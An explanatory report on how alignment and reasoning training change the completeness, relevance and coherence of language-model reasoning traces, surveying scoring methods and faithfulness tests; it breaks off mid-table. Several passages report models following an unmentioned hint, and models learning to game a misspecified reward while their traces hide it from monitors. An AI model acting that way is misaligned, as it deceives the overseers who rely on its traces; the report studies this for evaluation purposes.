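# How alignment training changes the completeness and relevance of a model's reasoning steps

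## Reasoning steps and the training that changes them

Large language models are programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of the strongest ones now work through a problem in writing before they give a final answer, which is the part the user asked for, such as a number, a program or a piece of advice. This written work is the model's *reasoning trace*, also called a "chain of thought". A *reasoning step* is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence or a single inference.

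A model gets its general knowledge from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Alignment training* comes afterwards and aims to make the model helpful and harmless. It adjusts the same network that writes the reasoning trace, so it can change the trace as well as the answer. The trace can lose steps, become shorter or include irrelevant material, though some training improves the reasoning. Many studies report only answer accuracy or trace length, which don't measure whether the steps are complete or relevant.

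### What a trace does, and how it can go wrong

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes a token, which becomes input for the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must therefore go through the written reasoning trace, which acts as working memory. On easier problems, the model could answer without a trace but tends to write one anyway. A missing step may therefore lead to a wrong answer on a hard problem. On an easy one, the network may have done the step internally, and accuracy will not change.

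Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three at £2 a pack, and a model has to work out what twelve pens cost. A good reasoning trace has two steps: twelve pens make four packs, and four packs cost £8.

| Property | What it asks | A trace that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the trace contain every step needed to get from the problem to the answer? | "Twelve pens, so £8." The number of packs is missing. |
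| Disclosure | Does the trace mention the things that in fact influenced the answer? | The user adds that a teacher got £9. The model follows the teacher and answers £9, but its trace never mentions the teacher. |
| Relevance | Does a step bear on the problem and help to solve it? | "Pens can leak, so it is best to store them upright." |
| Coherence | Does a step follow from the steps before it? | "Twelve pens make four packs, so five packs cost £10." |

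Another fault is *redundancy*, where the model includes correct steps that don't help it reach the answer, such as repeating a calculation.

Completeness and disclosure are easy to confuse. A trace can contain all the arithmetic a reader needs without mentioning that a hint in the prompt determined the answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) distinguish *monitorability*, which is how well a reader of the trace can predict properties of the model's output, from faithfulness, which is whether the trace reflects the computation inside the model. One common test of faithfulness is to check whether a trace mentions a hint that the model used.

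### The stages of training

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, or imitation. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows that the training objective gives every token of an example the same weight. The model therefore learns an example's length, style and omissions along with its content.

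*Reasoning training*, which comes next, is reinforcement learning that rewards correct, checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. The model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question, and the update depends on each attempt's "advantage", which is how far its score is above or below the group's average.

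Reasoning training strongly affects traces, and because it doesn't count as alignment training here, any comparison of saved models has to separate the effects of the two. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from thinking models, against 3–15% for comparison models. Planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the benchmarks. A language model labelled the behaviours in each response, so these figures describe the content of the reasoning, but they measure only how often a behaviour occurs, not how useful it is.

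*Preference training* rewards answers which people, or a model of their judgments, prefer. In the classic version, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high numbers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

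$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is everything the model writes in reply, and *r* is the reward. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a frozen reference copy. The KL term measures how far π_θ has moved from π_ref, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

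Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar goal without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen copy. DPO uses much less memory than the classic pipeline, which has to hold four networks in memory at once.

*Safety fine-tuning* trains a model on example responses to harmful requests so that it learns to refuse them. This is also imitation, but with different examples, and researchers often apply it to a reasoning model that is otherwise finished. Two side effects are *over-refusal*, which is refusing a harmless request, and the *safety tax*, which is a loss of reasoning accuracy.

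### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked pipeline

Real pipelines repeat and interleave these stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a Chinese company's account of its reasoning model, reports the rewards, data sizes and intermediate scores for a whole pipeline, so it is still a useful example even though newer models have long overtaken R1.

The company first trained a model named R1-Zero for reasoning directly from a pretrained base model, with no imitation training beforehand. A template had the model put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and the format, not on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses grew longer, and a set of reflective words including "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five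 to seven times as frequent, though a word count is a crude measure and does not assess the steps themselves. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

To make R1 itself, the developers went back to the base model. They took R1-Zero traces that had led to correct answers, had people and a language model rewrite them in a conversational first-person style, and trained the base model to imitate a few thousand of them. They then trained it on reasoning, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language. The resulting *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model at one point in its training) generated many new solutions. The developers kept only correct solutions whose traces had no mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. They combined about 600,000 of these examples with about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, and trained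 the base model on the combined set.

The last stage was reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Mathematics, coding and logic questions were still rewarded for correct answers. General questions were added only in the final 400 steps, and each was scored by one of two reward models. The helpfulness model scored only the text after the trace (in the paper's words, "we focus exclusively on the final summary"), to minimize interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the entire response, "including both the reasoning process and the summary". A reward model therefore judged the content of the trace for questions from the safety set, but not for a harmless question about cooking. The reward for keeping the trace in one language applied to both.

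| Checkpoint | How it came about | AIME 2024, % correct | Codeforces rating (programming contests) | AlpacaEval 2.0, % wins (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model, reasoning training | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model, imitation of a few thousand traces | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1, reasoning training | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model, imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
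| R1 | Dev3, mixed rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

Only Dev1 with Dev2, and Dev3 with R1, compare the same model before and after further training. Dev1 and Dev3 each started from the base model, so the gap between R1-Zero's 77.9% and Dev1's 59.0% is not damage that imitation did to a trained reasoner. DeepSeek-AI attributes the gap to the small set of examples. Comparing Dev3 with R1 cannot isolate the effect of the preference rewards, because the same stage also rewarded correct answers. All three columns score the final output, so they don't measure the completeness or relevance of the reasoning steps.

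### Three routes from training to trace

Alignment training can change a model's reasoning steps in three ways. The reward may depend on the steps themselves, training on answers may also affect the steps, or the model may imitate reasoning in its training examples that is short or came from another source.

A reward depends on the trace whenever the text being judged includes it, as it did for R1's harmlessness reward. The same is true of older chat models that reason inside the reply. Korbak and colleagues observe that these models' reasoning steps come under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output. Developers may also deliberately score a trace for brevity, valid steps or inoffensive wording. Korbak and colleagues think this could make models reason more safely, but could also make the trace a less faithful record of how the model decides.

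In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct responses to each, one that backtracked (went back to revise earlier work) and one that did not. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro as a stand-in for a human rater. It chose the response without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, whether it was given standard labelling instructions or simply asked to pick the better response.

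Their explanation comes from voting theory. Suppose that double-checking makes a response slightly worse on nine questions and corrects a wrong answer on a tenth. A rater who judges one question at a time will prefer the response without double-checking nine times out of ten, and a record of wins and losses does not show that the tenth question mattered far more. The argument is good, but the experiment supports only half of it. Both answers in every pair were correct, which excludes the cases where backtracking fixes a wrong answer and a rater would presumably favour it. The experiment also recorded only a rater's choices, not the reasoning traces of a model trained on them.

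Spillover can happen even when the reward doesn't depend on the trace. In the formula above, *y* is the whole output, even where *r* depends only on its final part, so when an answer scores well, the update also raises the probability of the tokens that led up to it. In Yan and Hewitt's training procedure, for example, a single advantage computed from the answer multiplies the update for every token in both the trace and the answer. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the same weights usually produce both texts, so tuning them for pleasing answers can shift the trace too.

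An early demonstration is *Thinking LLMs* (2024), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to write thoughts before ordinary chat replies. The model produced eight outputs for each instruction. A judge model scored the replies without seeing the thoughts, and the best and worst outputs, thoughts included, became a DPO pair. After four rounds, the thoughts were 61% shorter under a generic prompt and 30% shorter under a prompt that asked for a draft and an evaluation of it, although nobody had rewarded shorter thoughts. Chat quality rose over the same rounds, so the model may have cut padding. But the researchers measured length in characters, which doesn't show whether the lost text was padding or reasoning steps.

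Spillover can also make reasoning more elaborate. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a model with a thinking mode, under a reward for correct final answers only. Among correct responses, those with larger advantages were more like the thinking mode, and among wrong responses, the more thinking-like ones received smaller penalties. The thinking style was therefore associated with success, although the reward did not score style. A single training step shifted the model's internal activations towards the thinking mode. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) had models write long reasoning traces before chat replies and trained them against a preference reward model. The models gained 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks, which score the replies and not the reasoning steps.

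Training sometimes changes a model's answers but leaves its reasoning traces mostly unchanged. When Yan and Hewitt rewarded outputs that broke the stated task, the models learned to break it, but their traces mostly kept discussing the task as written. Such a trace can look relevant without disclosing what the model is doing. DeepSeek's report describes a more ambiguous case, in which the reward from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. The reward covered only the final summary, so a plausible cause is that it also affected the trace, but a contest score cannot confirm this.

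Imitation has the simplest effect on the trace, because the model learns to write what its examples contain. DeepSeek-AI says it started R1-Zero without human-written responses partly because they omit reflection and verification. Examples for general tasks also tend to be short. In the set of 800,000 examples, they averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 6,100 for mathematics. A request for a poem needs less reasoning than a competition problem, but a model trained on short examples may also write too little for problems that need longer reasoning.

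A trace can also differ from the model's own way of writing because another model or a person wrote it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss of reasoning ability in safety fine-tuning to this difference, and has the model rewrite the safety examples before training on them. However, the model may comment on the rewriting instructions inside the trace, and training on that text could teach it to write commentary instead of reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) attributes the loss to the same cause but argues that rewriting requires an existing safe response, which harmful requests often lack. It instead steers the model towards refusal and trains it on the safe traces the model then writes.

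## Scoring steps for completeness, relevance and coherence

Suppose that Mia buys the twelve pens from the earlier example and pays with a £10 note. How much change does she get? A full solution has three steps:

1. Twelve pens make four packs of three.
2. Four packs at £2 each cost £8.
3. £10 minus £8 leaves £2.

This trace can go wrong in ways that don't affect the answer. It has a *gap* if step 2 is missing, because nothing then explains the £8 in the last line. It has a *repeat* if the model writes step 2 twice, and an *aside* if a remark such as the earlier one that pens can leak appears between steps 2 and 3. The original and these three versions all end in the right answer, so telling them apart requires scoring the steps.

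There is no standard way to score reasoning steps. Lee and Hockenmaier, in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call existing practice "highly inconsistent" and sort the criteria into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Utility is close to what this report calls relevance. Completeness is not one of the four, although it is the first thing to check when training has shortened a trace.

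### Completeness

To find a missing step, a scorer has to know what ought to be there. An early solution was to compare the trace with a reference solution. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, did this with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. To measure how well a text *b* matches a step *a*, ROSCOE takes the sentence in *b* that is most like *a* and rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1:

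$$\mathrm{align}(a\to b)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1+\max_j\cos(a,b_j)\Big]$$

If the trace *h* has *N* steps and the reference *r* has *K* steps, then two of the scores are

$$\text{missing step}=\min_{i=1..K}\mathrm{align}(r_i\to h),\qquad \text{redundancy}=\min_{i=1..N}\mathrm{align}(h_i\to r)$$

Higher is better for both the missing-step score and the redundancy score. The missing-step score matches each reference step to the most similar step in the trace, then takes the worst of those matches. The redundancy score matches each trace step to the reference instead, so a trace step that resembles nothing in the reference lowers it.

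With the three-step solution as the reference, the full trace scores 1 for both missing steps and redundancy. If, in the trace with the gap, the closest remaining sentence to "Four packs at £2 each cost £8" has a cosine of 0.6, the missing-step score is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If the aside has a cosine of 0.2 with its closest reference step, the redundancy score falls to 0.6. The repeated step matches a reference step perfectly, so the redundancy score stays at 1. ROSCOE scores repetition separately by comparing each step with the ones before it.

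Golovneva and colleagues had five experts mark errors in model-written traces. They measured how well ROSCOE scores agreed with those marks using Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 1 when a score perfectly separates flawed traces from sound ones and 0 when the score is unrelated to the errors. The highest correlation across several error types was 0.64 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.95 on traces from a harder mathematics set, which the researchers had deliberately damaged. Both figures come from scores that need no reference, so they don't validate the two formulas above. Scores also shifted between datasets, so a cut-off that picked out repetition on one would have flagged almost every trace on another, including the sound ones. A ROSCOE score is therefore useful only when compared with another score on the same problems.

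A bigger difficulty is that the reference may be only one of several good solutions. Someone could reason that £10 buys five packs and Mia takes four, so she gets back the price of one pack, £2. That reasoning is complete, but it has no step matching "four packs cost £8", so the missing-step score would fall. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) gives the existence of several valid solutions as one reason to score traces without a reference.

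Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, used a checklist instead. A rater lists what the task demands, marks each item as addressed or not, and computes

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{requirements addressed}}{\text{total requirements}}$$

In the paper's worked example, the task has four requirements and the trace addresses three, so the score should be 3/4, although the paper gives 4/5. The method suits programming because a specification usually states what the program must do. Mia's problem states only one requirement, to find the change. To catch the gap, a rater has to add "find the number of packs" and "find the cost" to the list, which gives 2/3 for the trace with the gap and 3/3 for the others. But the checklist is then a reference solution, with the same bias against other ways of solving the problem.

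Without a reference or a specification, a person or a model has to judge what is missing. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that has a language model grade two properties from 0 to 4. "Coverage" is completeness, and "legibility" is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text.

| Score | Coverage | Legibility |
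|---|---|---|
| 4 | All the reasoning needed to reach the answer | Easy to follow, and in the language of the prompt |
| 3 | Most of the necessary steps | Mostly clear, with a few difficult phrases |
| 2 | Some relevant steps, but several important ones are missing | Partly clear, or a mix of languages |
| 1 | Only a few relevant concepts or steps | Only small pieces make sense, or only a few are in the right language |
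| 0 | None of the necessary steps | Gibberish, or entirely in another language |

The prompt includes scored examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that only computes the square root of 25 gets 2 for coverage. A trace that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem gets 3. A full solution in German to an English question gets 4 for coverage and 0 for legibility. By the same standard, the pens trace with the gap gets about 3 for coverage. The traces with the repeat and the aside get 4 because, by design, the rubric doesn't penalize wordiness or wrong turns.

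The rubric is for hard problems that the model has solved, so the example of Mia's pens only illustrates the scale. On an easy problem the model may not need its trace, and on a failed one the trace may be poor because the model's reasoning was confused. Emmons and colleagues tested the grader on a chemistry solution they had damaged by hand and on traces damaged automatically, and the scores fell as expected. They do not report how closely the grader agrees with independent human raters.

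On difficult benchmarks, the five models tested averaged between 95% and 99% of full marks for coverage, which leaves little room to detect an improvement, though a large loss would show. Scores also depend on the judge. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered Qwen3 235B's legibility score from 97.3% to 93.6%, a bigger change than most of the differences between models. Both judges come from Google, so this check can't rule out a preference for Gemini's style.

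Whether the gap in the pens trace is a fault depends on the reader. The rubric requires only non-trivial steps, and for most adults multiplying four by two is trivial. A rater could reasonably give the trace a 4 for an adult reader or a 2 for a seven-year-old. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's own ability implicitly determines which steps a trace may skip. Upgrading the judge halfway through a project could therefore change coverage scores even if the traces stay the same.

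Model judges also tend to be too generous. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step and deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps. Three models graded the remaining steps with the coverage rubric. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average grades were still 2.91 for o4-mini, 2.95 for GPT-4.1 and 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with a reference average of 2.17. The judges' grades also correlated only weakly with the reference grades, with a rank correlation of at most 0.33.

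The reference grades also came from GPT-4.1, but for these it was given the complete solution and the deleted steps. There are no human grades to show which set is right. But the same model graded much more strictly with this information, which is a good reason to give a judge a full solution or a checklist whenever one exists.

### Incomplete reasoning in code models

Xue and colleagues applied their checklist to the traces of six reasoning models on 100 Python programming tasks, 14 of them hard. Twenty-one computer science graduate students rated the 600 traces, with three raters for each task, and also marked whether each step was essential and whether it followed from the step before. The researchers had asked the models to reason in numbered steps, about six per task, so the results describe fairly tidy reasoning and may not hold for long raw traces.

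Raters agreed closely. For the average of three raters, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree completely, was 0.86 for completeness and 0.93 for both essential steps and logic. By the standard conversion, it would be about 0.68 for a single rater on completeness, so a project with only one rater per trace should expect noisier scores.

Completeness problems affected 44.5% of the traces, unneeded steps or overthinking 33.5%, and faulty logic 7.5%. Yet average completeness scores ranged from 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.99 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which seems too high when nearly half the traces had completeness problems. The scores are probably this high because most of the problems were missed edge cases, such as an empty file or a non-numeric value, which affected 32% of traces. Prompts often don't mention these cases, so they may not be counted among the requirements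 in the ratio. Deciding whether a trace should mention an empty file when the prompt doesn't is another judgment about what is obvious.

Incomplete reasoning was only weakly related to failure. The rank correlation between completeness and failing the task was −0.22 on hard tasks and −0.10 on the rest. A model can presumably handle an edge case in code without having planned for it, as a programmer can.

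The researchers also reran failed attempts, asking for 10% to 100% more steps. On the standard tasks, success rose only within narrow ranges, at around 50–60% more steps for the two Gemini models and around 80% for DeepSeek-R1, and then levelled off or fell. In one case, going from six steps to nine fixed the program because the new reasoning covered the cases of a missing file, non-numeric columns and an empty table. Some of the other gains may be luck, since a second attempt can succeed without extra steps. In a separate test, o3-mini corrected earlier failures both with and without guidance.

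The opposite experiment started with successful attempts and lowered the step budget until the model failed. Cuts of 10–30% often did no harm on standard tasks, but on hard tasks most models began to fail at a 10% cut. The hard-task result rests on very few cases, because the pass rates imply that each model had solved only two to five of the 14 hard tasks. When one trace shrank from seven steps to four, the new version no longer included reading the input file, writing the output or returning its path, and the program failed. In both experiments the model wrote a new trace to fit the budget, unlike in tests that edit an existing trace.

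### Relevance and redundancy

One way to measure whether a step helps is to ask how much easier it makes the answer to predict. Prasad and colleagues call this information gain. They train small language models to predict the answer from the reasoning so far, and compare the probability of the answer before and after each step:

$$\text{gain}(s_i)=\log p(\hat a\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-\log p(\hat a\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

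Here $s_i$ is the step and $\hat a$ is the trace's final answer. The trace's score is the lowest gain of any step.

Suppose the probability of "£2" is 0.10 at the start, 0.20 after the first step of the pens solution, 0.50 after the second and 0.95 after the third. With natural logarithms, the gains are 0.69, 0.92 and 0.64, and the trace's score is the lowest of these, 0.64. Repeating step 2 leaves the probability at 0.50, a gain of 0, and an aside about leaks should have a gain close to 0. Either one lowers the trace's score to about 0. In the trace with the gap, the last step raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.95. The lowest gain is then 0.69, so the incomplete trace scores slightly better than the full one. Information gain can therefore detect steps that add nothing, but not missing steps.

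Prasad and colleagues' metric was better than ROSCOE at detecting the harder cases. On science explanations that the researchers had damaged, its Somers' D was 0.67 for added irrelevant sentences, compared with 0.54 for the best ROSCOE score. ROSCOE was better at detecting verbatim repeats, at 0.83 to 0.66. Agreement with people was much lower, with the full set of metrics reaching 0.36 for human ratings of overall quality on GSM8K and 0.22 on DROP, a reading-comprehension set.

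The formula also treats a step as informative if it leads towards a wrong answer, because $\hat a$ is whatever answer the model gave. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates models that reason about audio, uses the same idea but measures progress towards the correct answer.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained a classifier, ReasonEval, on about 800,000 steps that people had labelled. It gives each step three probabilities: positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but makes no progress) and negative (wrong). The step's validity and redundancy scores are

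$$S_{\text{validity}}=p_{\text{positive}}+p_{\text{neutral}},\qquad S_{\text{redundancy}}=p_{\text{neutral}}$$

A trace's validity score is the lowest of its steps' validity scores, and its redundancy score is the highest of their redundancy scores. If the classifier gives a neutral probability of 0.05 to each original step in the pens solution and 0.80 to the repeated step, the trace has a redundancy score of 0.80. A missing step changes the scores little, because the classifier has no sentence to label.

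Redundant steps are much harder to detect than wrong ones, judging by tests against human labels. Xia and colleagues report the area under the curve, the chance that a flawed solution gets a worse score than a sound one, so guessing would give 50%. Their best classifier reached 91% for solutions with a wrong step but only 66% for solutions with a redundant one. The ROSCOE scores they tested reached 53% and 54% on redundant steps, barely better than guessing. Xia and colleagues attribute the difficulty of detecting redundancy to its ambiguity.

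Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, agree that people's judgments of which steps are necessary are often subjective. They avoided this problem by taking ordinary solutions and adding steps they knew were unnecessary: exact copies, paraphrases, needlessly small sub-steps, circular reasoning and irrelevant facts. Evaluators built to catch errors, including ReasonEval, struggled to distinguish these from the necessary steps. Lee and Yu propose replacing them with CAID, which combines four measurements and needs no training.

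| Signal | How CAID computes it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Local similarity | Cosine between the step and the one before it | High: the step repeats its neighbour |
| Goal alignment | Cosine between the step and the question | Low: the step is off topic |
| Information density | Log perplexity (how unpredictable the text is) divided by length | Low: the step is wordy and predictable |
| Semantic delta | 1 minus the cosine between the trace before and after the step | Low: the step adds little |

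CAID marks steps with high local similarity or low goal alignment for deletion, and steps with low density or a low delta for merging. It would delete the repeated step in the pens trace, but the aside could be harder to detect because it mentions pens and so resembles the question, perhaps more than "£10 minus £8 leaves £2" does. Lee and Yu used CAID to cut 31–53% of the tokens from traces with little loss of accuracy, but the answer can stay correct even when the cuts remove steps a reader needs.

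All these methods treat a trace as a list, but long traces from reasoning models go back, check and start again. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, turn the trace into a graph instead. GPT-5 divides the text into steps, labels what each step does, and finds the steps that state an answer. The program links each step to the next and adds shortcuts, for example around a mistake that the model later corrects. It then lists the routes from the start to a correct answer, shortest first, and GPT-5 checks whether the steps on a route are enough to derive the answer. The first route that passes is the shortest effective path. The redundancy ratio is the share of steps outside it:

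$$R=\frac{|V|-L}{|V|}$$

where |V| is the number of steps and *L* is the length of the path. The full pens trace has *R* = 0, and a repeat or an aside makes it 1/4. The gap either leaves *R* at 0 or, if GPT-5 rejects the two remaining steps as insufficient, leaves no valid path to score.

Across 896 questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 150 steps per trace with a shortest path of about 12, and its average *R* was 0.78. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, *R* was 0.34. When a check confirms an earlier step, the graph gets a shortcut around the check, so every successful check counts as redundant. R1's high *R* therefore doesn't mean that most of its reasoning was wasted. Nobody knows beforehand which check will find an error, and Zhao and colleagues argued that the rare check that does can justify the small amount of extra work spent on the rest.

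Comparisons between companies' models are also doubtful. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 390 tokens per step and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21, so a "step" can hardly mean the same thing for both. Zhang, Li and colleagues also model traces as graphs in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, so the approach is not tied to one set of rules.

### Coherence

A step's coherence depends only on the steps before it, so a judge can assess it without seeing the later ones. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built this into a method called causal stepwise evaluation (CaSE). For step *k*, a model judge gets the question and steps 1 to *k* − 1, and assesses whether step *k* is coherent. It separately scores relevance, which is whether the step is grounded in the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. The judge never gets the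 later steps or the final answer, because they could make an early step look better than it was.

In the pens trace with the gap, the steps before "£10 minus £8" establish only that there are four packs. The £8 has no source, so the step fails on coherence. A coherence score can therefore catch a missing step if a later step depends on it. The aside fails on both coherence and relevance. The repeated step is coherent, but judges could disagree about its relevance because it concerns the problem but adds nothing new to the solution.

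CaSE can also undervalue a good step because the judge doesn't see the steps that follow. If a solver introduces a quantity that becomes useful only three steps later, the judge may call it irrelevant. This problem affects relevance scores but not coherence scores.

To test the method, six experts in mathematics teaching labelled the steps in 200 solutions, half from GSM8K and half from a harder set, with three experts labelling every step of each solution. Plain accuracy is misleading because most steps are fine. If nine in ten steps are relevant, a judge that labels every step relevant is 90% accurate. Do and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives relevant and irrelevant steps equal weight. That judge would have a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

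| Judge | Coherence, GSM8K: whole trace → CaSE | Coherence, harder set: whole trace → CaSE | Relevance, harder set: whole trace → CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.498 → 0.611 | 0.471 → 0.623 | 0.475 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.763 → 0.762 | 0.700 → 0.681 | 0.697 → 0.702 |
| GPT-4o | 0.759 → 0.772 | 0.695 → 0.696 | 0.704 → 0.711 |

Hiding the later steps helped a small judge a great deal but made almost no difference to a large one, so anyone with a strong judge could use either method for these two properties. In both cases, agreement with experts was around 0.7 on the harder set, which is high enough to compare averages over many traces but too low to trust the verdict on a single step.

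Model judges also reject some correct steps. Mittal and Arike replaced one step in each of their 450 solutions with a plausible but illogical one. When shown the altered step and the steps before it, DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 95% of the changes, o4-mini 92% and GPT-4.1 83%. But DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 30% of the original, correct steps, compared with 10–11% for the other two judges.

Even a 10% false-alarm rate per step matters if a solution passes only when every step passes, which is how Do and colleagues score solutions. The median solution in Mittal and Arike's set had 13 steps. If o4-mini's false alarms were independent, it would fail about three-quarters of flawless solutions of that length. Reporting the share of steps that pass is safer.

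### Choosing a score

The table gives each score for the pens traces. The figures with an asterisk depend on the cosines and probabilities assumed above. The coverage and CaSE rows show the scores a careful judge would probably give.

| Score | Full | Gap | Repeat | Aside | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE missing step | 1 | 0.8* | 1 | 1 | Problems with one standard solution |
| ROSCOE redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6* | The same, for off-topic steps |
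| Requirements addressed | 3/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | Code and other tasks with a specification |
| Coverage, 0 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Hard problems that the model solved, with no reference |
| Lowest information gain | 0.64* | 0.69* | 0* | about 0* | Idle steps in short traces |
| ReasonEval redundancy | 0.05* | 0.05* | 0.80* | high | Cheap screening of mathematics |
| CoTJudger redundancy ratio | 0 | 0 or none | 1/4 | 1/4 | Long traces with backtracking |
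| CaSE coherence, share of steps | 3/3 | 1/2 | 4/4 | 3/4 | Any trace with clear steps |
| CaSE relevance, share of steps | 3/3 | 2/2 | 3/4 or 4/4 | 3/4 | Any trace with clear steps |

No row separates all four traces, so an evaluation needs at least one score for missing steps and one for extra steps. For new work, a model judge with a reference or a checklist is better than ROSCOE's missing-step formula, because the judge can accept a different route to the answer. ROSCOE's repetition scores are still useful for finding exact copies with little compute.

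Trace length can distort several of these scores. ROSCOE's redundancy formula and the information-gain score report the worst step in a trace, and ReasonEval reports the most redundant one. A longer trace has more chances to contain a bad value, even if its steps are no worse on average. Alignment training often changes length, so an evaluator should also check the average over steps, because a drop in the score may only reflect extra text. ROSCOE's missing-step score has the opposite bias. It is computed by searching the trace for a match to each reference step, so extra text can raise the score but never lower it.

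Most of the human labels behind these methods are for mathematics, with some for code and reading comprehension. Some evidence suggests that judges do worse on prose. In Mittal and Arike's test, the illogical steps that o4-mini caught had a much higher density of mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. Much of the reasoning that alignment training affects, such as deciding whether to answer a medical question, contains no symbols. Before relying on a judge for such traces, an evaluator should have people label a sample and check that the judge agrees with them.

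## Testing whether a trace leaves out what decided the answer

The scores described so far come from reading the trace, so they can't detect an influence that is missing from it. If the prompt for Mia's problem accidentally included the answer, the model could copy the £2, write the three correct steps around it and still get full marks. To find such an influence, an experimenter has to change either the trace or the prompt and see what happens to the answer.

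### Editing the trace

Many current tests originate in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled 100 traces from a preference-trained, 175-billion-parameter chat model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, then split the traces into sentences.

The *truncation* test cuts the trace short and asks the model for its answer. For Mia's problem, the model would answer with no steps, then with step 1 only, then with steps 1 and 2, and finally with all three. If it answers £2 every time, the answer doesn't depend on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning *post-hoc* because the model wrote it after the answer was settled.

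In the *inserted-mistake* test, experimenters replace one sentence of the trace with a wrong version, let the model continue from there, and then ask for the answer. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two and gets 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, so the model was using its trace. The test can mislead when a model notices the mistake and corrects it, because the unchanged answer makes it look as if the model ignored the trace. Reasoning models correct themselves more often than other models, so this could distort a comparison between the two.

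The *filler* test replaces the whole trace with dots. If a model uses the extra tokens only as computing time and does the real work internally, dots should help as much as words. Lanham and colleagues found that dots did not raise accuracy. Rewording the traces barely changed accuracy, so the traces' benefit did not come from information hidden in the phrasing. But their traces averaged only four sentences, and the results may not hold for the much longer traces of current models.

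The summary of the truncation and mistake tests plots how often the edited trace led to the original answer against how much of the trace came before the edit. The area above this curve is 0 if editing never changes the answer, and it grows as the answer depends more on the trace.

| Question set | Area, truncation | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy without → with trace, % |
|---|---|---|---|
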